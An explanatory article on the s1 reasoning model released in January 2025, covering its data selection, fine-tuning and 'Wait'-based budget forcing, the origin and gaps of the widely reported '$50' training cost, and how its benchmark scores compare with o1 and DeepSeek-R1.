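# The "$50 reasoning model": how Niklas Muennighoff's s1 was received in early 2025

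## What was s1, and why did it attract attention after DeepSeek-R1?

s1 is a language model that ten researchers from Stanford University, the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and the company Contextual AI released on 31 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Its makers aimed it mainly at problems in mathematics and science. Within days the press had attached a price of under $50 to it.

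OpenAI had introduced reasoning models to the wider public in September 2024 with o1. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reported that o1 did better the more time it spent on a question. Researchers call this test-time scaling, which means getting better answers by using more computation when someone asks a question, in addition to the computation used in training. OpenAI did not disclose how it achieved this, and a number of groups set out to reproduce it.

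The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, judged R1 to be on par with o1 on the standard tests, and DeepSeek let anyone download its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Investors reacted on Monday 27 January. McKenna (2025) reported in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* that the chipmaker's shares fell 17%, erasing roughly $600 billion of its market value, and that the Nasdaq index fell by more than 3%. Nusca (2025) noted in Fortune the next morning that this was the largest one-day loss of value by any company in US history. Much of the alarm was about cost, since DeepSeek said it had spent less than $6 million on training, a small fraction of what American laboratories reportedly spent. s1 came out that Friday, 31 January.

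In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for "the simplest approach to achieve test-time scaling and strong reasoning performance". The low cost was a by-product of that simplicity rather than the goal, and the abstract doesn't mention a price. Niklas Muennighoff, then a PhD student at Stanford, became the public face of the project. A podcast interview with him that March, TWIML AI's *Inside s1* (2025), had "Under $50" in its title. He was one of four joint first authors, with Zitong Yang, Weijia Shi and Xiang Lisa Li. Muennighoff and Yang started the project, while the idea of training on only 1,000 examples came from Shi and a senior co-author, Luke Zettlemoyer.

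### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries answers and receives a reward for good ones. For R1 the reward was about as plain as a reward can be: 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics or coding problem and 0 otherwise, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. The model writes a whole group of answers to the same question, and the training program scores each answer against the rest of its group:

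score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 16 out of 64 answers are right. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the program adjusts the weights to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problems. The drawback is that the model has to produce a lot of text. Epoch AI estimated about 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the first round of R1's reinforcement learning, though it had to guess the number of questions per step and warned that the total could easily be half that.

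Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains an existing model further to reproduce example answers. At each point in an example, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. People can write the examples, but long worked solutions take them a great deal of time, and a model that already reasons well can produce them much faster. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. When the teacher is a reasoning model, the student learns from the teacher's reasoning traces (the text of its intermediate steps) as well as its answers.

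DeepSeek used both methods. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a first model, R1-Zero, that the company trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its answers grew longer as training went on, and it began to check its own work and to try other approaches. At one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning. But R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, so for R1 itself the company built a longer pipeline:

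1. It collected a few thousand readable examples of reasoning and fine-tuned the underlying model on them.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on the result.
3. It had the improved model generate a large number of answers, kept the good ones, and used them for another round of supervised fine-tuning. Epoch AI gives the size of this set as about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others.
4. It finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, partly to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

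Epoch AI drew attention to the third step because it showed that a limited amount of fine-tuning on reasoning traces can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner. The s1 recipe consists almost entirely of such fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, and they fine-tuned on 1,000 examples where DeepSeek had used about 800,000. But DeepSeek had to produce a model that could reason before it had any such traces to train on, whereas the s1 team could take its traces from a Google model that already reasoned. The novelty of s1 was how few examples it needed, since DeepSeek had already released several small models distilled from R1 along with R1 itself.

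### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

With so few examples, the choice of examples matters a lot, and the team spent most of its effort on it. The team first collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from NuminaMATH, a large collection of mathematics problems from websites. Others came from science olympiads and standardised tests such as the American law school admission test. The team also made two small sets: 182 questions from the probability section of Stanford's qualifying exams for PhD students in statistics, and 23 brain-teasers of the sort that trading firms use in job interviews.

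They then sent the questions to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking through its API and saved the reasoning trace and answer for each. They removed duplicates and questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use to evaluate s1, then filtered the rest for quality, difficulty and diversity.

The quality filter was mostly routine cleanup. Dropping questions on which the API had returned an error left 54,116, and dropping those with formatting faults, such as references to nonexistent images, left 51,581. The researchers then selected 384 examples from sources they already trusted and added them directly to the final set.

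To select for difficulty, the team gave every question to two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and one with 32 billion. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their attempts with the reference solutions. If either Qwen model had solved a question, the team discarded it as too easy. This removed slightly more than half of the remaining questions and left 24,496. The team planned to train the larger Qwen model, so the filter removed questions it could already solve.

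The last step was meant to make the questions diverse. Claude sorted them into domains such as geometry, number theory or biology, using mathematicians' system for classifying their literature, extended to other sciences. The team then picked a domain at random, drew one question from it, and repeated this until it had 1,000 examples. The draw favored questions with long reasoning traces, on the assumption that harder problems take more steps. The finished set, s1K, covers 50 domains.

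None of these filters checked whether Gemini's answers were correct. When the team later had a Claude model grade the 1,000 answers, only 53.6% passed. Keeping only hard questions also meant keeping many that Gemini got wrong. The team left the wrong answers in because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning, and a trace can show how to break a problem down, check a step or abandon a bad idea even when its final answer is wrong. If a model can learn to reason from a set in which nearly half of the answers are wrong, it is probably learning a way of working more than any particular piece of mathematics.

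Yang (2026) later gave a similar explanation in his doctoral dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI*. He treats s1 as a case of sample-efficient reasoning and argues that 1,000 examples suffice because the starting model already has a latent ability to reason, acquired in pretraining, the long first phase of training on an enormous body of text. On this view, fine-tuning draws out an ability more than it creates one. This is an interpretation, but it fits the results better than the idea that 1,000 worked problems could teach a model competition mathematics from scratch.

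### Training, and the word "Wait"

The team made s1-32B by fine-tuning Alibaba's already trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K. They went through s1K five times in batches of 16 examples, making 315 small adjustments to the model's weights. They trained the model to reproduce the traces and the answers but not the questions. The run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, or about seven GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour).

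Fine-tuning gave the team a model that reasons at length, but not the control over reasoning length that they needed to show test-time scaling. They added that control with a technique they called budget forcing, which they apply while the model is running. Normally s1-32B ends its reasoning by producing a special marker and then writes its answer. To shorten the reasoning, the program inserts the marker once the model has used a set number of tokens, which forces it to answer with what it has. To lengthen the reasoning, the program blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". The model then continues reasoning, often by rechecking its work so far.

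The paper illustrates this with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". The model first counted two. The program suppressed the marker and appended "Wait", and the model then reread the question, counted again and correctly arrived at three.

The team also measured the effect beyond the single raspberry example. Prolonging the reasoning raised the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The researchers also tried other words, which made even less difference. With two extensions, "Wait" beat "Hmm" by one AIME problem and tied with it on the other two tests. So there is not much evidence that the word itself matters, as opposed to simply making the model continue.

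The method is limited because the model starts repeating itself in loops if the program blocks the marker too often, and because the text eventually outgrows the context window, the maximum length the model can handle. To use still more computation, the team turned to parallel methods, in which the model answers the same question several times. The simplest is majority voting, which takes the most common answer.

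More obvious ways of controlling the length of the model's reasoning worked less well. The researchers tried stating a limit in the prompt, but the model could not reliably count its own tokens. When they gave it a number of steps instead, it wrote longer steps. They also sampled answers repeatedly until one had the desired length, but accuracy fell as that length increased. Their explanation was that the model tended to be on the right track from the start in short answers, while long ones contained a lot of backtracking. This is a reason for caution about test-time scaling in general, because a long reasoning trace may only mean that the model is having difficulty with the problem.

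Other researchers soon adopted budget forcing as a convenient tool. For example, the 2025 paper *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, whose title states its conclusion, applied it to Qwen3 models and to the small models distilled from R1, adding "Wait" up to 12 times. A second look can expose a mistake in counting letters or solving equations, but it helps less when the model never learned the fact in question.

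### The open release and s1.1

*Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner* (Meyer, 2025) reported that DeepSeek had released R1's weights and outlined its method but had held back its training data, and that a group at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had started a project called Open-R1 to fill in the gaps. In the same weeks, the s1 team published its model, the 1,000 examples and the code, which gave anyone with access to a few powerful processors everything needed to repeat the work.

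This helps to explain why specialists took notice before the newspapers did. In a Bluesky thread titled *s1*, posted on 3 February, Kellogg (2025) singled out the absence of reinforcement learning and the tiny amount of data, and called budget forcing the quirkiest part of the paper. Kellogg was most surprised that training on the full pool of questions barely improved on training on the chosen 1,000. R1-Zero, which had drawn the most excitement of anything in DeepSeek's release, had reached its results by reinforcement learning alone, whereas s1 got a long way using only imitation. Kellogg also noted the low cost of the run, which became the most widely repeated detail.

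Later in February, the team released s1.1, which was trained on the same 1,000 s1K questions but with reasoning traces from R1 instead of Gemini. The share of correct answers in the training set rose to 63%, and s1.1 performed better than the original s1-32B. Budget forcing was unchanged. Although the headlines were about s1-32B, s1.1 has since become the usual reference version. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, a 2026 survey, lists the project as s1.1 and describes models in several sizes.

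## Where did the "$50" come from, and what did it leave out?

The main text of the s1 paper gives the training time, about 7 GPU-hours, but no price. Other people converted the hours into dollars, and within a week three figures were circulating: $6, about $20 and under $50.

### How the figures spread

The $6 estimate came first. In the thread of 3 February, Kellogg listed the 16 processors and the 26 minutes and added "so what, ~$6?", without showing a calculation. Two days later the programmer Simon Willison shared Kellogg's notes on his blog in a post titled *S1: The $6 R1 Competitor?* Willison (2025) stated Kellogg's guess as fact, giving $6 as the cost of 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

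At about the same time, the technology news site TechCrunch published the larger figure, reporting, citing the paper, that the researchers had trained their model for under $50 in cloud computing credits. Muennighoff told TechCrunch that the necessary computing power would cost about $20 to rent. Of the three figures, only his came from a named member of the team, and it was less than half the headline figure.

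Most of the other coverage followed TechCrunch, so a reader who saw the $50 in four or five places was probably seeing copies of one article. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI’s o1-preview* (2025) has the $50 in its headline, and its last paragraph wrongly describes Muennighoff's $20 as the value of the hardware used to develop the model. The $20 is the rent for one training run, not the cost of developing the model, and a single H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars to buy. Sherwood News' *AI researchers trained an OpenAI competitor in 26 minutes* repeated the $50 without qualification, down to the phrase "cloud compute credits". Silicon UK's *Researchers Deliver High-Performance AI Model For Under $50* attributes the price to the researchers themselves. Windows Central took the price from TechCrunch and relied on The Verge for Google's rules on using Gemini.

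Some early reports did explain what the money had bought. TechSpot reported that training a reasoning model from scratch costs millions and that the team had fine-tuned an existing model instead. Gizmodo warned under the headline *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* that copying finished models is cheap while training better ones probably remains expensive.

Both the $50 and the $6 figures were still in use in March. The $50 was in the title of Muennighoff's TWIML AI interview of 3 March, which, according to a listener's published notes, put the price of 16 H100s at $40 an hour on Prime Intellect, a marketplace for renting processors. Three weeks later, *For a fistful of dollars* (2025), in The Economist, attributed the $6 to the researchers and compared it with the $6 million that DeepSeek had spent. *AI on a Budget* made the same contrast, "Not six million.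 Six.", in MultiLingual, a magazine for the translation industry.

### The price of seven GPU-hours

The calculation behind all of these figures is short:

16 processors × 26/60 of an hour = 6.93 GPU-hours

The run therefore cost 6.93 times the hourly rent of one H100, so each published price implies an hourly rent. For comparison, Silicon UK reported at the time that H100s could be rented for as little as $2 an hour, and Prime Intellect's price of $40 an hour for 16 comes to $2.50 each. The lowest of these rates, $1.49 an hour, was for the newer H200 on Prime Intellect's marketplace, according to *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with the company's founders.

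| Basis of the price | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| The $6 guess | $0.87 (implied) | $6 |
| Low H200 rate | $1.49 | $10 |
| Low H100 rate | $2.00 | $14 |
| Prime Intellect, 16 H100s | $2.50 | $17 |
| Muennighoff's $20 | $2.89 (implied) | $20 |
| The $50 ceiling | $7.21 (implied) | $50 |

Muennighoff's figure fits market prices best, and another project's costs also support it. The NovaSky group at Berkeley released its own reasoning model in January 2025, and its post *Sky-T1* reports that training took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. That works out to $2.96 per GPU-hour, and at that rate the s1 run would have cost $20.50.

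The $6 figure is too low, because it requires a rent of 87 cents per processor per hour, well under even the low rate for an H200. "Under $50" is true but loose, because it holds at any hourly rent up to $7.21. That figure may have been meant to leave a margin. Part of any rental goes to loading the model and the data before training starts, and a full hour on 16 processors at Prime Intellect's rate would have cost $40.

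The training run itself cost roughly $14 to $21 at early-2025 GPU rental prices. The gap between $6 and $50 got some attention, but it is tiny compared with the costs that all three figures omit.

### What the price did not cover

By far the largest omission is the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which anyone can download free of charge. Alibaba has not published a price for training it, but a rough estimate is possible. Training a model on one token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter: two to make the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. The model has 32.5 billion parameters, and Alibaba's technical report gives the size of the pretraining data as 18 trillion tokens. This gives:

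6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed, a realistic rate for a large training run, performs some 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The job would then take about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or $7 million at the rent of $2.89 per GPU-hour implied by Muennighoff's figures. This estimate could easily be off by a few million dollars, because Alibaba may have used other chips and paid other prices. It also leaves out the further training that taught the raw model to follow instructions, along with all of Alibaba's experiments. Even so, the s1 run added about one part in 350,000 to the computation already used to train the model.

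The cost of the teacher model, Gemini Flash Thinking, is harder to estimate. Google hasn't said what it spent on the model, which served many other purposes, so any share assigned to s1 would be arbitrary. The 59,029 reasoning traces are a more direct cost. TechCrunch noted that Google was offering the experimental model free within daily limits, so the team may have paid little or nothing for the traces, but Google still had to supply the computing power. The team needed traces for far more questions than the 1,000 it used, because it chose those partly by the length of their traces.

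The $50 also left out the difficulty filter, a step in choosing the data in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded about 103,000 attempts, two for each of 51,581 questions. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens for that model. If each attempt and its reference solution together came to 1,500 tokens (a guess), the grading cost about $460 before counting Claude's replies, more than twenty times the price of the training run.

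Muennighoff and colleagues also trained models that they did not release as s1. To find out whether 1,000 examples were enough, they trained one on the full pool of 59,000, which took 394 GPU-hours, or about $1,140 at the same rental rate. They trained others on sets of 1,000 picked at random, for variety alone or for length alone. These runs provided the only evidence that the selection mattered.

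*For a fistful of dollars* acknowledged that s1 piggybacked on Qwen, but argued that this alone can't bring costs down to single digits, and credited the choice of data for the rest. That is correct but incomplete. The long run helps to show how much each contributed. Starting from Qwen took the bill from about $7 million to $1,140, a factor of roughly 6,000. Cutting the data to 1,000 examples brought it down to $20, a further factor of 57. The second saving is large and is the team's own achievement, but the team itself saved less than the figure suggests, because it had to collect and filter the whole pool before discarding most of it.

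None of the published prices included salaries either. The paper lists ten authors, and a single PhD student is paid more than $20 a day.

The $50 also leaves out what users pay for each answer, which rises with every added "Wait". Bruegel (2025), the Brussels economics institute, described a general shift in the industry's spending from pretraining to fine-tuning and the computation needed to answer users' questions. The price of a training run therefore covers a shrinking part of what a reasoning model costs over its lifetime. This hardly matters for a model that a few researchers use, but if a model has millions of users, the cost of answering them could soon exceed the cost of training.

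### Comparing s1 with DeepSeek and other cheap models

DeepSeek's $6 million was the cost of a starting model, while s1's $6 did not include the cost of one. The comparison was popular because it made s1 look a million times cheaper than DeepSeek's work.

*It Wasn't Me*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy, traced the January panic to the mistaken claim that DeepSeek had trained R1 for only $5.6 million. That sum was the rent for the computers used in the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek's report on V3 stated that the sum excluded earlier research and experiments. It therefore had the same gaps as the s1 price, except that it included pretraining.

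Some people doubted that even the final run could have been so cheap. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* instead asked why it hadn't been cheaper, since DeepSeek had got rather modest speed out of its processors. The reason was probably the design of V3, a "mixture of experts" in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many specialised parts. Eight of these parts handled each token, and DeepSeek had spread them over different processors, so the processors had to keep sending data to one another.

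V3 also provides a check on the estimate for Qwen. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than for Qwen. The training took about 2.7 million GPU-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had restricted for export to China. At that speed, training the Qwen model would have taken about 3 million GPU-hours and cost $8.5 million at $2.89 an hour. The two starting models probably cost about the same to train, give or take a few million dollars.

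The cost of turning V3 into R1 became public only in September 2025, when Nature published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put it at $300,000. This is the figure to compare with the $20 for s1, and it is about 15,000 times as large. Much of the gap exists because DeepSeek was paying for reinforcement learning, which the s1 team could skip by using Gemini's traces.

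Sky-T1 is a much closer match. The NovaSky group also started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and used supervised fine-tuning on another model's traces, 17,000 examples from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. The s1 team used one-seventeenth as many examples and about one twenty-second of the GPU time. Because the starting model and general method were the same, this comparison gives a fairer idea of what careful data selection saved than any comparison with DeepSeek. s1 was also not the first cheap reasoning model, since *Sky-T1* had advertised its price in its title several weeks earlier.

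Costs fell further in April 2025, when a team at the University of Southern California produced the best version of Tina, a family of small models, for $9. The team used reinforcement learning, normally the expensive method, but kept the cost down by training only a small number of weights added to a 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model could already reason because DeepSeek had distilled it from R1.

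| Model | Cost of the added training | What it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Tina (best version) | $9 | A small model distilled from R1 |
| s1-32B | About $20 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| Sky-T1 | About $450 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
| R1 | About $300,000 | DeepSeek-V3 |

Read from top to bottom, the table is close to a ranking by how much of the reasoning someone else had already paid for.

### Does it matter that the price was incomplete?

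The critics thought the headlines invited a false conclusion. Gizmodo wrote that s1 did not show that anyone could train even a small model from scratch for $50, because it had "piggybacked" on Gemini's training. *For a fistful of dollars* made a similar point about Qwen, which could already write, ask questions and produce code before the s1 team began. Both objections are right, and nothing in the paper contradicts them. The paper openly named the starting model and the teacher. It was misleading to compare the cost of fine-tuning with the budgets of companies that train models from scratch, and journalists did this more often than the researchers did.

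The $20 figure can be defended against the critics as a marginal cost, the cost of one more training run when the base model and dataset already exist. Alibaba's millions are spent whether or not anyone fine-tunes Qwen, and one more download costs Alibaba almost nothing. Most of the team's own expenses don't have to be repeated either, because s1K is also public. A student who wants to repeat the experiment doesn't have to query Gemini 59,000 times or pay for Claude to grade anything, so the student can budget about $20 and disregard the $7 million.

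The two sides are answering different questions. The marginal cost is what someone needs when deciding whether to try an idea on an existing model. But working out how much money it takes to produce a capable reasoning model, or whether the large laboratories are wasting theirs, requires the full cost, including what other companies spent building the earlier models. The press treated the marginal cost as if it were the full cost. This was an easy mistake to make in February 2025, since investors had just lost a great deal of money over a similar figure from DeepSeek.

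Without a starting model, a comparable sum bought far less, even a year later. Willison (2026) quoted figures from nanochat, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's project for training small language models from scratch as cheaply as possible. In January 2026, matching GPT-2 took about three hours on eight H100s and cost $73, a 600-fold drop from the about $43,000 OpenAI had spent training it in 2019. But GPT-2 could barely keep a paragraph coherent and was nowhere near able to do competition mathematics.

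## Was s1 a rival to o1 and R1?

By its makers' own scores, s1 rivaled o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024, in mathematics but scored lower in science. It trailed the finished o1 and R1 on every test. TechCrunch nevertheless wrote that s1 performed about as well as o1 and R1 on tests of mathematics and coding. In their abstract, Muennighoff and colleagues had compared s1 only with o1-preview, and only on competition mathematics.

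Muennighoff and his colleagues tested s1 on three benchmarks. AIME 2024 is a math competition for high school students, with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. MATH500 has 500 competition math problems of varying difficulty. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant subject scored 69.7%.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
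|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| s1-32B without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1-32B | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

In the abstract, Muennighoff and colleagues put s1's lead over o1-preview at "up to 27%", and they kept the phrase when they published the paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. The 27% is a relative gain on AIME, where s1 scored 56.7% and o1-preview scored 44.6%. The difference of 12.1 percentage points amounts to fewer than four of the 30 problems. On MATH500, the relative gain was 9%.

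These scores do not support the coding claim, because none of the three tests involves programming. Neither does AIME 2025, which the team added later. Only 18 of the 1,000 training questions came from computer science.

s1's improvement over its starting model is more impressive. Fine-tuning raised the number of AIME problems it solved from 8 to 15, and budget forcing added two more. On MATH500, fine-tuning added 43 correct answers and budget forcing added two. s1 solved one fewer AIME problem than Gemini Flash Thinking, the model that had written its training examples.

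Newer models soon surpassed these scores. In March 2025 Muennighoff and colleagues added OpenAI's o3-mini to their comparison, which scored 83.8% on AIME 2024 and 80.9% on AIME 2025 at its highest setting.

### How certain are the scores?

With only 30 problems, an AIME score is a rough measurement. If the problems were a random sample from a large stock of similar ones, the standard error of s1's score would be:

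√(0.567 × 0.433 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percentage points

The 95% interval for s1's AIME score then runs from about 39% to 74%, which includes o1-preview's score and barely reaches o1's. The two larger tests are more informative. s1 beat o1-preview by 7.5 points on MATH500 and trailed it by 13.7 points on GPQA, and both gaps are too large to be explained by which questions happened to be on the tests. The best statistical evidence that s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics therefore comes from MATH500, although the "27%" figure came from AIME.

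The choice of questions is one source of error, and variation between runs is another. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed that their scores could change between runs even with all the random choices switched off. A tiny numerical difference, caused for instance by processing questions in batches of a different size, could change one token after thousands of identical ones, and the model would then write a different solution.

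In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of variation in nine smaller models. They ran each model 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices, and found that AIME 2024 scores could vary by as much as 15 points. Scores also depended on the evaluation software. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 averaged 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with another.

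Published scores for the same model can differ widely. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scores 72.6% on AIME 2024 in the main table of the s1 paper and 58.3% in its appendix. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, measured 77.8%. For s1's starting model, Wu got 13.3%, half the figure in the s1 paper. When two models' scores come from different reports, a gap of a few problems is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

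s1's own row in the table also combines different settings. According to the appendix, the 56.7% on AIME came from adding "Wait" four times, a setting at which the model scored 92.2% on MATH500 and 58.6% on GPQA. The 93.0% and 59.6% came from adding it twice, which gave 53.3% on AIME. In his dissertation, Yang lists s1-32B with the AIME score it had before any budget forcing, 50.0%, and on that figure the relative lead over o1-preview shrinks from 27% to 12%. The differences are small, but they show why *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* argues that researchers should report the budget and the stopping rule as part of the system they are testing.

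### Does adding "Wait" make the model better?

The s1 paper shows scores rising as the model reasons for longer, much as they do in the curves OpenAI had published for o1. Wu examined the method's components separately to find which one produced the increase, using the s1 team's published outputs and new runs of four other models on AIME 2024.

Most of the rise in s1's scores came from cutting its reasoning short at the lower limits. Every model that Wu managed to interrupt scored better as the limit rose, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before it was trained on reasoning traces. A model gets fewer problems right when it has to answer before it has finished, so its scores can rise with the limit even if it has no special skill at using extra time. s1 tolerated interruption better than the ordinary models. It could still answer correctly with only a third of its usual text, probably because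 long traces often reach the answer early and then go over it again.

Adding "Wait" had a much less regular effect. s1's score stayed fairly steady at first, rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, then kept fluctuating because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. The published 56.7% is the score with four "Wait"s, but someone solving a new problem without an answer key wouldn't know to stop there.

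The other models mostly gave the same answers again. After a second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word in 87% of cases. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 kept the same answer about 99% of the time after the first "Wait", and its score didn't change. These results are weaker evidence against s1 because Wu prompted the models again after they had finished, whereas the s1 program intervenes before the model has finished reasoning.

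Some evidence supports budget forcing. On AIME 2025, s1 solved 8 problems without it, 9 with one "Wait", 10 with two and 11 with four. When the team blocked the end marker twice without inserting any text, the MATH500 score fell from 93.0% to 90.2%, but inserting "Wait" or "Hmm" prevented the loss. However, s1.1 gained nothing on either year's AIME from one or two additions, and only three points on GPQA. This may be because s1 tended to stop too early and s1.1 did not.

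A model can give fewer false answers to factual questions without getting many more right. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that longer reasoning reduced one distilled model's false answers by more than 12 points on a test of facts. In 89% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, the model had declined to answer.

Wu's broader objection concerns the purpose of test-time scaling. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero learned to write longer solutions and got better at solving problems as it did so, whereas budget forcing mostly makes a finished model gradually worse. This criticism seems right about the lower part of the s1 curve. In the upper part, where s1 was supposed to exceed its normal performance, the gain is two problems on one exam and three on the next.

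### Were 1,000 examples enough?

To test their selection of the s1K training data, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same starting model on other datasets and compared the results with those of the model trained on s1K. They estimated 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test questions 10,000 times. For these comparisons they capped the reasoning at about 30,000 tokens, and the model trained on s1K scored 50.0% on AIME 2024.

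On AIME, the model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%, and the interval for its difference from s1K ran from 27 to 3 points worse. The model trained on a set chosen only for variety of subject scored 26.7%, with an interval from 40 to 10 points worse. Training on the 1,000 longest traces also gave a lower AIME score, though the interval just reached zero, and a slightly higher GPQA score than s1K. On the two tests other than AIME, most of the intervals touched or included zero. The case for careful selection therefore depends heavily on 30 AIME problems, and the intervals don't account for the chance that another random 1,000 examples would have done better.

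The model trained on the full pool of 59,000 examples scored 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than the model trained on s1K. The team concluded that the extra data brought no substantial gain. But the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment couldn't have detected even a fairly large benefit. On MATH500 the interval is much narrower, from 2.6 points worse to 2.2 better, but both models scored near 93%, which left little room for more data to help.

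Muennighoff and Tatsunori Hashimoto, s1's senior author, later took part in a much larger study of the same question, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025). The team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, changing one step of the data preparation at a time. In each, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and evaluated the resulting model on eight tests of mathematics, code and science.

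*OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* reports that performance rose steadily as the training set grew from 316 examples to 31,600, so the team continued to 1.2 million. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025, beating s1-32B on both exams with less than a quarter of its parameters. The team also trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the OpenThoughts data and on the s1.1 set, and the OpenThoughts data gave better results.

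The study supports some of the s1 team's choices. Selecting hard questions, or questions that drew long responses, beat random selection by 4 to 6 points in mathematics and code. Removing wrong answers brought no significant benefit, which fits the decision to leave them in s1K. The study gives less support to the choice of varied questions. For code, questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, against 36.4% for a mixture of sixteen. This weakens the general idea that a more mixed set is better, although the s1 team spread their questions over subjects, not sources.

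So more data does help, at least for a small model. The s1 result still supports the narrower claim that 1,000 examples can deliver much of the gain when the starting model is strong. A separate group got a similar result with LIMO, which was fine-tuned from the same starting model on 817 examples and scored 56.3% on AIME 2024.

### Latent ability or memorized problems?

The s1 team hypothesized that the result came from a latent ability to reason that Qwen had acquired in pretraining. They compared this with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", an earlier proposal that a chatbot learns nearly all it knows in pretraining and needs only about 1,000 examples to learn how to present it.

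By 2026 Yang had strengthened the claim, arguing that later training cannot bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied, and that pretraining is therefore the true bottleneck.

Results from a smaller starting model fit this view. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 over ten seeds and found that it averaged 19.0% on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 56.7% in the s1 team's own evaluation. The testing conditions differed, but hardly by enough to explain a 38-point gap. Both versions were trained on the same data, so most of the gap must come from the larger starting model, which may have had a latent ability to reason or a greater capacity to learn from a few examples.

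Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the latent view. They let the 7-billion-parameter models try each problem up to ten times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. If fine-tuning only made the model more reliable at things it could already do, the starting model should have caught up with more attempts. Instead, s1.1's lead on AIME 2024 grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten. A defender of the latent view can reply that the starting model never reasons at such length unless someone trains it to, so ten short attempts don't reveal what it could do. That is a fair reply, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because any skill that appears after a little fine-tuning then counts as having been there all along.

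Yang's stronger conclusion doesn't follow from s1 in any case, because more fine-tuning could still help even when a small amount achieves a lot. OpenThinker3-7B scored 50 points higher on AIME 2024 than the small s1.1, which started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

Pretraining may also have included the test problems themselves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of a problem and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Qwen2.5-7B did this for 21% of MATH500 and a version specialized in mathematics for 55%, compared with 4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta. The specialized Qwen model also answered 54% of the problems correctly when shown only the first 60%. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B completed four of the 30 problems and Llama none, while on AIME 2025 neither completed any.

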